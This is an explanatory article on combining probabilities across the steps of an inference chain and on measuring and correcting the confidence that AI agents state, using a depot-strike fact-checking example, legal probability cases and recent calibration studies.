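Every link meets the standard, but confidence in the conclusion is only 0.82, which falls short of it. The expected loss is 0.177 × 19 = 3.36 for publishing the conclusion and 0.82 for withholding it, so the agent should report the claim as unresolved.

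Becoming certain of the date would raise the total only to 0.87, and the agent would have to become certain of three of the four links to reach 0.95. If it improved all four equally, each would need a probability of about 0.987, the fourth root of 0.95. The odds at 0.987 are about four times the odds at 0.95, so the evidence for each link would need a likelihood ratio about four times as large.

The chain rule doesn't require the links to be independent, because the conditional probabilities already reflect any dependence. The 0.95 for the date is the probability that it is 3 May if the footage is genuine and shows the depot. An agent that estimates the date without assuming those two things may get a different number.

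### When the dependence is unknown

Suppose the agent did judge each link on its own and got the same four figures. It knows how likely each link is to fail, but not whether the links tend to fail together.

The chances of failure are 0.05, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.05. If no two links ever fail together, the chance that some link fails is the sum, 0.19, and the total is 0.81. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the same 5% of cases, and the total is 0.95. In general:

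1 − (sum of the chances of failure) ≤ P(all links hold) ≤ probability of the weakest link

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds. If the links were independent, confidence in the whole chain would be 0.82, which is close to the lower bound. An agent with a few strong links can therefore use the lower bound with little reduction in its reported confidence. With four links at 0.70, the bounds are almost useless, since confidence in the chain could be anywhere from 0 to 0.70.

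Assuming independence can do great harm when the events are rare. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes the case of Sally Clark, whom an English court convicted in 1999 of murdering her two babies. A paediatrician had testified that one unexplained infant death in a family like hers had a probability of about 1 in 8,500, and squared this to get about 1 in 73 million for two. But siblings share genes and a home, so the two deaths may not be independent. If a family that had lost one baby had a 1 in 100 chance of losing another, the probability of both deaths would be 1 in 850,000. Neither figure is the probability that Clark was innocent, because double murders of babies are also very rare. An appeal court overturned her conviction in 2003.

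### Shared errors and second routes

One mistaken assumption can break several links. Suppose the agent judged the first three depot links on the assumption that the account's owner lives nearby, but there is a 10% chance that the owner is a propagandist whose videos are never what they claim to be. If the whole chain has a probability of 0.823 when the assumption is true, its overall probability is 0.90 × 0.823, or 0.74.

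It is better for an agent that notices this risk to add the assumption to the chain as a link of its own. If the agent instead lowered each of the three links by 10%, it would count the same risk three times and bring the total down to 0.60.

A second route to the conclusion can raise the total. Suppose the agent finds a leaked launch log from force X that lists a strike on the depot on 3 May. The log has a 0.80 probability of being genuine and, if it is, a 0.90 probability of being accurate, which gives 0.72. The log doesn't show that the video is real, but either route would establish that force X struck the depot that day. If the routes fail independently, the probability that at least one holds is:

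1 − (1 − 0.823) × (1 − 0.72) = 0.95

The combined figure barely meets the standard, although neither route does so alone. But if there is a 4% chance that one forger made both the video and the log, and each route's own total stays the same, the combined figure falls to about 0.93.

### Treating a likely step as certain

People often skip this arithmetic. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) described a shortcut in which people choose the most likely intermediate conclusion and then reason as if it were certain.

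For example, an agent might think there is a 70% chance that some missile fragments come from model M and a 30% chance that they come from model N. Force X fires 90% of all M missiles and 20% of all N missiles. If the agent takes the shortcut of settling on model M, it will put the probability that force X fired the missile at 0.90. The correct figure is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.69. The agent can also make this mistake by recording "the missile is model M" in its notes as a confirmed fact, because it will then ignore the 30% chance of model N in the next round.

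In *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, Johnson and Halpin (1974) tested how well soldiers reason through several steps. They gave 18 enlisted men 24 problems about an unidentified army division, which could be air, armoured or mechanised. Some problems provided information about the division itself, while others provided it only about a battalion or a company, so the soldiers had to work through one or two intermediate steps. With more steps, their estimates became more extreme compared with the correct ones.

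People can also be too cautious. In another experiment that Johnson and Halpin describe, 21 people judged reports from sources of varying reliability. The odds they gave were mostly too cautious, but they didn't lower those odds enough for less reliable sources, and they were generally too confident with the least reliable source.

Later research on categories supports the same conclusion. *Reasoning with uncertain categories* describes experiments in which changing the features of the less likely category did not affect people's predictions, although it should have.

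Breaking an inference into small steps seems to help people combine evidence correctly. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin (1982) had people evaluate trial evidence in several equivalent ways. When people combined a lot of evidence in their heads, they counted redundant testimony twice and sometimes treated contradictory testimony as support. They made neither mistake when they judged the same evidence in small logical steps. Johnson and Halpin similarly suggest that people should judge the individual steps and a computer should combine them. An agent could likewise judge the steps and leave its harness to combine them, although these experiments tested people rather than language models.

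### The conjunction problem in law

Courts can, as a matter of procedure, treat a likely step as certain. *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (Hunt and Mostyn, 2019) discusses a 2014 English case about whether a mother had turned off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen. The three possibilities were that nobody had turned it off, that a student nurse had done so by accident, and that the mother had done so deliberately. A lawyer asked the judge to decide first whether anyone had turned it off, and only then who.

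The judge thought it just more likely than not that someone had, and used 55% as an illustration. Under the lawyer's approach, this would become a certainty. If the judge then put the chance that it was the mother at 40%, the nurse would be left with 60% and would appear to be responsible. The chain rule gives a different answer:

| Explanation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody turned it off | 1 − 0.55 | 0.45 |
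| The nurse did, by accident | 0.55 × 0.60 | 0.33 |
| The mother did, deliberately | 0.55 × 0.40 | 0.22 |

No explanation is more likely than not, and the likeliest is that nobody touched the oxygen.

The Court of Appeal criticised this kind of reasoning in 2018, in an appeal from another judge's decision. It relied on an earlier judgment that one can't properly say there is a 25% chance that something has happened, because either it has or it hasn't. Hunt and Mostyn reply that the probability describes the judge's degree of belief. Mostyn was the judge in the oxygen case, so he is defending his own decision, as the article acknowledges. But the reply is sound, and it also applies to an agent checking whether a past strike took place.

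The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a more difficult problem in his 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable*. Suppose a claimant has to prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. If each element has a probability of 0.70, both meet the civil standard of more likely than not. But if the elements are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.49. A court that checks each element separately would find for the claimant, even though the claim as a whole is probably false.

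The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists this conjunction problem among the challenges to modeling legal proof with probability theory. In *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018) consider it one of three difficulties that theorists must resolve before building a general model.

To solve this, Cohen proposed a different kind of probability, which he called inductive, under which a combined claim is as well supported as its weakest part. *Cohen on inductive probability and the law of evidence* defends ordinary probability against this problem and five other paradoxes he raised. Cohen's rule would give the depot claim 0.95, which is also the upper Fréchet bound. But if the agent's figures are correct, about 18% of such claims will be false.

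Schwartz and Sober argue in the *William & Mary Law Review* that the problem disappears if the claimant must prove the claim as a whole as well as each element. They find nothing in logic or probability theory that rules out this requirement, and they say most jury instructions allow it.

Others reply that the elements of a real case are rarely independent. Two elements at 0.70 could have a joint probability anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70, so the claim may well meet the standard. Dependence makes the problem less common but doesn't solve it.

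Another reply is that courts should compare whole explanations and choose the best one. Hunt and Mostyn see merit in this, but the best available explanation can still be improbable, as in the oxygen case, where its probability was 45%.

Schwartz and Sober's answer fits an agent best. In the depot case, the 0.95 standard came from the harm of falsely accusing force X. That harm is the same whichever link is wrong, so the standard has to apply to the whole claim.

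### Does multiplying give figures that are too low?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who multiply the probabilities of many stages tend to get a result that is too low. He cites a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75%.

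Yudkowsky blames three mistakes:

- People don't raise the later probabilities enough to reflect success at the earlier stages.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome.
- They avoid probabilities near 1, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

A simple model shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a candidate is weak and passes each stage with probability 0.4, and a 20% chance that he is strong and passes each with probability 0.9. At the start, his chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a candidate who keeps passing is probably strong, so if he reaches the sixth stage, his chance of passing it is 87%. His actual chance of passing all six is 0.8 × 0.4⁶ + 0.2 × 0.9⁶, or about 11%. Once he has passed four, his chance of passing the last two is 72%.

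The second mistake could slightly affect the probability of the depot claim, because force X could still be responsible if the weapon link failed. If force X had a 50% chance of being responsible in that case, the probability would be about 0.84 instead of 0.82.

The chain rule is correct, and all three mistakes are in how people use it. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he calls the method "a doomed methodology", a verdict quoted in the reference page *Multiple stage fallacy*. One surprising nomination can't show that the method is usually wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

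Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. A commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. Another pointed out that Kaufman had about 30 stages, and that adjusting each for success at all the earlier ones would be very hard. Settling the matter would require comparing multiplied and direct estimates for many events with known outcomes, and neither side offered such a comparison.

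Multiplying probabilities along a chain compounds errors in either direction. If four links each have a true probability of 0.95, their product is about 0.81. An agent that rates each link at 0.90 gets 0.66, and one that rates each at 0.99 gets 0.96. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were far too confident, so agents like them may well get products that are too high.

An agent can guard against both errors by keeping the chain short, estimating each link's probability on the assumption that the earlier links are true, and also estimating the probability of the whole claim directly. If the direct estimate differs widely from the one calculated from the links, the agent should find out why before reporting either.

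### Summarising a trajectory

An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its reasoning, searches and results on a task. The agent may state a confidence at each step, which developers then need to combine into one number. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compares using the confidence at the last step, the lowest confidence at any step, and the mean across steps. It also uses the chain rule of probability to derive a product of the step confidences.

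An example from Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, shows how much the choice matters. An agent had to name a former headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Over seven steps, its confidence was 70%, 65%, 60%, 55%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and it found the right man. The table applies the same four summaries to this trajectory and to the depot links:

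| Summary | Depot links | Headmaster question |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The product is right for the depot but absurdly low for the headmaster, because the final argument may not depend on every step of the search. In the headmaster case, the agent had abandoned its first search directions, so its doubts about them had little bearing on its answer. Li and colleagues found that agents changed direction in 87% of trajectories on one set of difficult research questions, with an average of 8.5 changes per trajectory.

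Multiplying the confidence of each step assumes that every step is necessary and that no error can be undone. Under that assumption, an agent that is 95% confident at each of 50 steps has only an 8% chance of success. Taking the minimum also counts abandoned steps, and it doesn't reflect how several small risks add up. Taking the mean can hide a fatal step among strong ones. For example, nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 average 0.90.

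Using only the last step assumes that the agent has carried its earlier doubts forward. Zhang and colleagues tested the three simpler summaries on simulated household tasks and online shopping. These are the results for a standard agent:

| Summary | Household AUROC | Household ECE | Shopping AUROC | Shopping ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.913 | 0.306 | 0.863 | 0.335 |
| Mean | 0.783 | 0.286 | 0.758 | 0.342 |
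| Minimum | 0.667 | 0.255 | 0.608 | 0.329 |

The last step's confidence was best at separating success from failure. The minimum was slightly better calibrated, but all three measures were poorly calibrated. When the agent kept each step's confidence and the reasons for it in memory, the ECE of the last step's confidence fell to 0.109 on the household tasks, which suggests that calibration had been poor partly because the agent forgot its earlier doubts.

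Li and colleagues also found that, once the agent had finished, its confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the mean, minimum or maximum confidence across steps. This result does not show how well confidence predicts correctness earlier in a trajectory.

### Methods that track uncertainty between steps

Two methods try to account for how steps affect each other. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step an uncertainty *U*, based on the probabilities of the words the model wrote, and a weight *W*. With *N* steps, the total is:

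√( (1/*N*) × Σ (*W* × *U*)² )

Squaring the uncertainties makes a highly uncertain step count for more. If all the weights are 1, uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.30 but a score of 0.46. The weights depend on how far the agent seems to have strayed from the question and how well its actions match what it finds. In the main version, a statistical model learns from hand-labelled examples to estimate whether the agent is on track.

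The weights matter more than the squaring. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, the mean had an AUROC of 0.611 with Llama 3 70B, an older open model. Squaring without weights raised it to 0.629, and the learned weights raised it to 0.783. Simpler weights that needed no labelled examples raised it to 0.809. But with GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the learned weights gave 0.778, no better than the mean's 0.781.

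The method relies on the uncertainty at each step being accurate, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. It also averages over the steps, so with equal weights, a chain of 40 steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, gets the same score as a chain of four such steps. That makes sense for a search with many dead ends, but not for an argument in which every step is necessary.

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) divides a step's uncertainty into the part that arises at that step and the part inherited from earlier decisions. Suppose an agent is equally likely to decide that a video shows town A or town B, and then always searches for news from the town it chose. The search step looks certain when considered alone, but it inherits all the uncertainty of the first step, because a different choice would have led to a different search.

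To estimate this, the method runs the agent ten times and samples ten possible decisions at each step. The more the alternatives at one step differ from the decision the agent took, the more uncertainty the method carries into the next step. It then adjusts for length, because longer trajectories would otherwise always look more uncertain. Its AUROC, averaged over five models, was 0.771 on computer tasks, compared with 0.748 for the best competing method, and 0.628 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.593.

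The gains are modest for a method that needs about a hundred samples at every stage of the task. The method also assumes that the same decisions always lead to the same results, which isn't true of a search engine whose index keeps changing. More seriously, like repeated answers from one model, it can't reveal a mistake the agent makes on every run, such as misreading the time zone of a Telegram post.

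Neither method produces a probability that an agent can compare with a standard of 0.95. To get one, the agent should finish searching, then list the links its final argument uses and give each a conditional probability. The harness can then multiply these. If the product is 0.82 but the agent reported 0.95 at its last step, it may have forgotten a doubt or given one of the links too low a probability.

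## Checking an agent's stated confidence against results and correcting it

The harness's product is only as accurate as the probabilities the agent supplies. The only way to check these probabilities is to compare them with the agent's results on many past cases. Researchers have done this mainly for coding tasks and hard research questions, and in both areas the agents were far too confident.

### Coding agents judging finished work

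In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A fresh agent running the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it worked. The reviewer could read the code but not run it. The tasks' own tests showed which solutions worked. In a second version, the team told the reviewer to look for faults before giving its estimate.

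| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Average estimate after looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

An agent that ignored the code and always stated its model's success rate as its confidence would have had a better Brier score than the team got with any prompt it tried. For GPT-5.2-Codex, its score would have been 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.23, compared with 0.31 for the best prompt.

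Looking for faults clearly helped in some cases. One reviewer gave a plausible one-line change an 85% chance of working. The fault-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that a later part of the program would still leave out the new information, and the change did fail. But a general drop in confidence also improves calibration when most solutions fail. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 to 12 points for working and broken solutions alike, so it became more pessimistic without getting better at spotting failures. The other two models lowered their estimates more for broken solutions, but with only 100 tasks this could be chance. Fault-finding also cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per task.

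Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. When the team asked for predictions before any work started, all three models agreed on 87% of tasks about whether a solution would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the fault-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. An investigator who treated the models' agreement as independent confirmation would have been badly misled.

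### Research agents at the end of a search

*Last Step Matters*, which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, reports more encouraging results. Five open models worked on 646 questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart ask for facts that are hard to find on the web, and Humanity's Last Exam asks expert-level academic questions. The agents stated their confidence at every step. For searches of at least 11 steps, the averages were:

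| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 77% | 65% |
| Success rate | 31% | 31% |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.85 |

At both points, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, so no confidence group was underconfident. Yet at the end of a search, the agents' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well.

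The agents' stated confidence predicted success only at the very end. Even after 90% of the steps, the AUROC was below 0.70, and combining stated confidence with four measures based on word probabilities did not help. Li and colleagues attribute this to the agents' frequent changes of search direction. The correlation between confidence and eventual success stayed below 0.15 before the last change of direction and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

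This pattern held for both easy and hard questions. It is only a correlation, since nobody tested whether preventing the agents from changing direction made their early confidence more useful.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that the agents they tested were much too confident, and that confidence partway through a task predicted little about the outcome. Their results differ for confidence at the end of the task, where the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for the coding reviewers, close to chance, and 0.85 for the research agents.

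The type of task can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also ran three models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. The halfway figures were higher than those for research questions. They suggest that agents change direction less often when their commands alter files, so early confidence better predicts the result.

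A more likely reason is that the agents had different information when they gave their estimates. The research agents rated their own work and had their search results in front of them, so they could tell if no page matched every clue in the question. The coding reviewers saw only a finished solution that they couldn't run, and broken code can look much like working code. The models and the mix of easy and hard tasks also differed. Nobody has tried both designs on the same tasks, so we don't know how much each difference matters.

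Overconfidence seems common. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for their confidence. All three produced estimates that were useful for ranking but too high to use as probabilities.

### Does web search raise confidence more than accuracy?

Search results can make a wrong answer look well supported. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools. They measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong in every version of the test:

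| Questions | Version | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | No tool | 15.5% | 0.88 |
| | Trained to use the tool | 43.1% | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (search) | No tool | 18.7% | 0.86 |
| | Trained to use the tool | 27.4% | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics (code) | No tool | 12.2% | 0.97 |
| | Trained to use the tool | 18.2% | 0.87 |

Search increased the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while running code reduced it. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns results, even when they don't answer the question.

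But search probably narrowed the overall gap between confidence and accuracy on Natural Questions, from roughly 0.7 to 0.53, because accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence in wrong answers by only 7. On HotpotQA, the gap stayed at about 0.7.

Better search tools also have mixed effects. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), agents searched a fixed collection of documents with a basic or a stronger search engine. The stronger one raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 15% to 35% and cut its calibration error from 69% to 55%. It also raised o3's accuracy from 49% to 63%, but increased its calibration error from 13% to 17%. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested agents on forecasting, found that search helped with economics and sports but often made no difference or did harm in politics and in science and technology. An evaluator should therefore measure calibration with the search tools the agent will use and on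 the kind of claim it will check.

### Figures for frontier models

Published calibration figures go out of date quickly:

| Date | System | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Grok 3 (Research) | BrowseComp-ZH | 13% | 39% |
| April 2025 | Doubao (Deep Search) | BrowseComp-ZH | 26% | 61% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, basic search engine | BrowseComp-Plus | 56% | 14% |
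| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | 46% | 50% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 34% | 46% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 49% |

The first two rows come from *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), the Chinese benchmark that Li and colleagues later used. The last three come from the reference article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces figures from the company Scale AI. Scale AI uses a root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

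The tests in the table differ in difficulty and in how they calculate the error, so the table does not show that calibration became worse after 2025. Developers have also released newer models since February 2026.

How often a model declines to answer can also change between releases. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model declined to answer factual questions from memory less often than Mythos 5 did. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its overall score was slightly lower. These results don't measure whether its stated confidence was accurate, but a correction fitted to the older model may not suit the newer one.

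### Restarting after a low-confidence answer

A harness can use an agent's final confidence even when it is poorly calibrated. In *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent answered a question, stated its confidence, and started again if that confidence was below a threshold. If none of ten attempts reached the threshold, the agent gave the answer with the highest confidence. The team used practice questions to find the lowest threshold above which answers were more accurate than average by a set margin.

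These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model, on BrowseComp:

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 |
| Most common of ten answers | 47.5% | 10 |
| Most common, weighted by confidence | 52.2% | 10 |
| Restart from scratch | 52.1% | 3.8 |
| Restart and avoid earlier answers | 54.5% | 3.9 |

Restarting was not always the most accurate method. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese questions, the most common of ten answers was right 59.9% of the time, slightly more often than any version of restarting. But restarting needed fewer than four attempts on average instead of ten.

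The method works because it relies on how answers rank by stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% to 94% were right at most 53% of the time, but answers with a confidence below 70% were almost never right.

Li and colleagues compared restarting an agent with interrupting it partway through to make it reflect whenever its confidence fell below 80%. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate for both models on all three benchmarks. Low confidence was a better sign of failure at the end of a run than halfway through, which helps explain the difference. Halfway through, 64% of runs with confidence below 90% went on to fail, hardly more than the 62% of all runs that failed. At the end, 88% of runs with confidence below 90% had failed, and these made up 76% of all failures.

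These benchmarks don't test how an agent handles a question whose answer nobody could find, which is a risk in fact-checking. Their questions all have answers, and the *BrowseConf* prompt tells the agent to assume so. If each attempt at an unanswerable question has a 10% chance of producing a wrong answer with high confidence, the chance of at least one such answer in ten independent attempts is about 65%. A harness should therefore limit restarts, allow "unresolved" as an answer, and check calibration for the whole procedure, including restarts. It should also keep the evidence from every attempt, so that a restart doesn't erase, for example, a copy of the depot video from 1 May that the first attempt found.

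### Rescaling stated confidence

The simplest way to correct an agent's confidence is to learn from past cases how far off it usually is. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, *a* and *b*:

ln(corrected odds) = *a* × ln(stated odds) + *b*

Software fits *a* and *b* to past answers with known outcomes. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, for example, a stated 60% becomes 31%, 90% becomes 52% and 99% becomes 79%. To reach the depot's standard of 0.95 after this correction, the agent would have to state about 99.96%.

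Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to cut GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, but the model's estimates remained just as poor at separating successes from failures. After such a correction, nearly every estimate has to be close to the 35% success rate. If a fact-checking agent's estimates separated true claims from false ones this poorly, correcting them would stop it from reporting false claims with 95% confidence, but it could then report almost nothing as established.

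The figure of 0.01 is probably also too good. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 35% would typically miss the actual success rate on 100 new tasks by about four points. The paper doesn't mention a separate set of test tasks, so the team may have fitted and tested the correction on the same tasks.

Platt scaling transfers badly to tasks with a different success rate. A correction that lowers an agent's average stated confidence to 35% will make it much too cautious on tasks where it is right 70% of the time.

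A simpler method, temperature scaling, divides the log of the stated odds by a constant. It can pull a stated 90% towards 50% but never below it, so it can't fully correct an agent that is usually wrong when it states 90%.

### Calibrators that use the whole trajectory

Unlike rescaling, a calibrator that looks at how the agent worked can improve discrimination. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, January 2026) describes one. It uses the probabilities of the words the model wrote to calculate 48 features of a trajectory, such as how sure the model was at the first and last steps, how much this changed between steps, and how many steps it took. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then turns these features into a probability that the answer is right.

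The best version beat the agents' own stated confidence on all three benchmarks in the main comparison. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it cut the ECE from 0.45 to 0.10 and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71. On Humanity's Last Exam, it cut the ECE from 0.66 to 0.03, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of the ECE improvement there therefore came from lowering confidence overall, since the agent was usually wrong. The method can work with a few hundred labelled examples, but it needs word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

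Zhang and colleagues also tested how well calibrators transfer to new tasks. In each cell below, the first figure is for a calibrator trained on other tasks and the second is for one trained on the test's own kind of task:

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | HotpotQA | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.73, 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.63, 0.71 |
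| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | StrategyQA | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.69, 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.50, 0.03 | 0.65, 0.64 |
| Seven data sets | GAIA (tasks for AI assistants) | 0.12, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.69 |

Calibrators transferred well between similar tasks but poorly between factual questions and difficult science. On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred calibrator ranked answers as well as one trained on that exam, but its probabilities were far too high. In such cases, a modest number of labelled examples from the new task might be enough to correct the overall level of the probabilities.

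### Training an agent to state honest probabilities

Developers can also train the model itself to be better calibrated. Ordinary reinforcement learning for factual questions rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, so it encourages guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) adds a penalty based on the Brier score.

A short calculation shows why this favours honesty. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the agent states *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is:

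*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

For a given answer, the agent can change only *q*, and the average penalty is smallest when *q* = *p*. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, and stating 95% gives 0.27. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

Squaring the distance between *q* and the outcome is essential. Without the square, an agent that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

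The full reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. An agent that states honest probabilities earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², on average. This increases with *p*, so the agent should also choose the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty is also proper but lacks this advantage, because an honest 50% answer would earn 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn zero.

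Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, on HotpotQA questions from which they had sometimes removed the necessary paragraphs:

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on six other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Training with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The improvement carried over only partly to new tasks. An ECE of 0.21 is about half the original error, but it is still large for an agent that has to meet a standard of 0.95.

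The reward gives an honest agent little reason to look for answers to hard questions. If the best answer has a 20% chance of being right, the agent earns only 0.04 on average. When Xuan and colleagues used the same reward to train a small search agent, its accuracy on Natural Questions was only 22%, compared with 43% after ordinary training. They changed the reward so that even the least confident right answer earned more than any wrong one. Accuracy rose to 46%, but the ECE was 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the plain Brier reward and 0.53 for ordinary training. Agents trained with the new reward on a fixed copy of Wikipedia also remained better calibrated than ordinarily trained ones when they searched the live web.

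These methods judge only the final answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara trained an agent to predict at every step whether the whole attempt would succeed. The agent was again Qwen2.5-7B, and it carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and it still completed about 20% of its tasks.

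Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful ones, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its confidence also became better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

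A single AUROC mixes an agent's ability to recognise hard tasks with its ability to recognise which attempts at the same task are going badly, so Hathidara then separated the two. The household agent seemed to improve only at recognising hard tasks. In a second simulation, another agent also improved at recognising bad attempts, though only early in its attempts. In fact-checking, recognising hard tasks would help an agent see that dating a video will be difficult, but would not help it see that its current attempt has gone wrong. Hathidara trained a separate agent for each simulation, so the results show that the method can work in more than one setting, but do not show that a trained agent stays calibrated in a new one.

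### How many cases a check needs

Suppose an agent states 90% for 100 independent findings and 80 prove correct. If it were really right 90% of the time, the standard error of the observed share would be:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

The result is too low by 0.10, which is more than three standard errors. A calibrated agent would do this badly only about once in 500 such checks, so the agent is almost certainly overconfident. But 100 findings are too few to show precisely how overconfident it is, because its true success rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%.

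Smaller errors take more cases to detect. The table gives the approximate number of findings needed for an 80% chance of detecting the error, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

| Stated confidence | True success rate | Findings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 85 |
| 90% | 85% | 315 |
| 95% | 85% | 55 |
| 95% | 90% | 185 |

An evaluator needs about 185 findings stated at 95% confidence to detect that only 90% of them are correct. If the agent states 95% for only one finding in five, the evaluator needs about 925 findings in total.

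Small samples also distort the ECE. If an evaluator spreads 100 answers evenly over ten confidence groups, chance alone will produce an ECE of around 0.10 for a perfectly calibrated agent. Using fewer groups reduces this problem but can hide errors that cancel out within a group.

Findings from the same investigation are often wrong together, for instance because they rely on the same account. If the 100 findings came from 20 investigations with five findings each, and outcomes within an investigation were correlated at 0.3, they would be worth about 45 independent findings. The shortfall of 0.10 would then be just over two standard errors.

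A harness that checks calibration after every case can use an e-value to avoid the problem of optional stopping. To test a stated confidence of 90% against a suspected true rate of 80%, the harness starts the e-value at 1, multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 after each right answer and doubles it after each wrong one. After 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the e-value is about 85. If the agent is calibrated, the e-value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

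### Checking calibration without enough ground truth

In real investigations, the truth often stays unknown. If nobody ever establishes who fired the missile at the depot, the agent's finding can't be used to measure its calibration.

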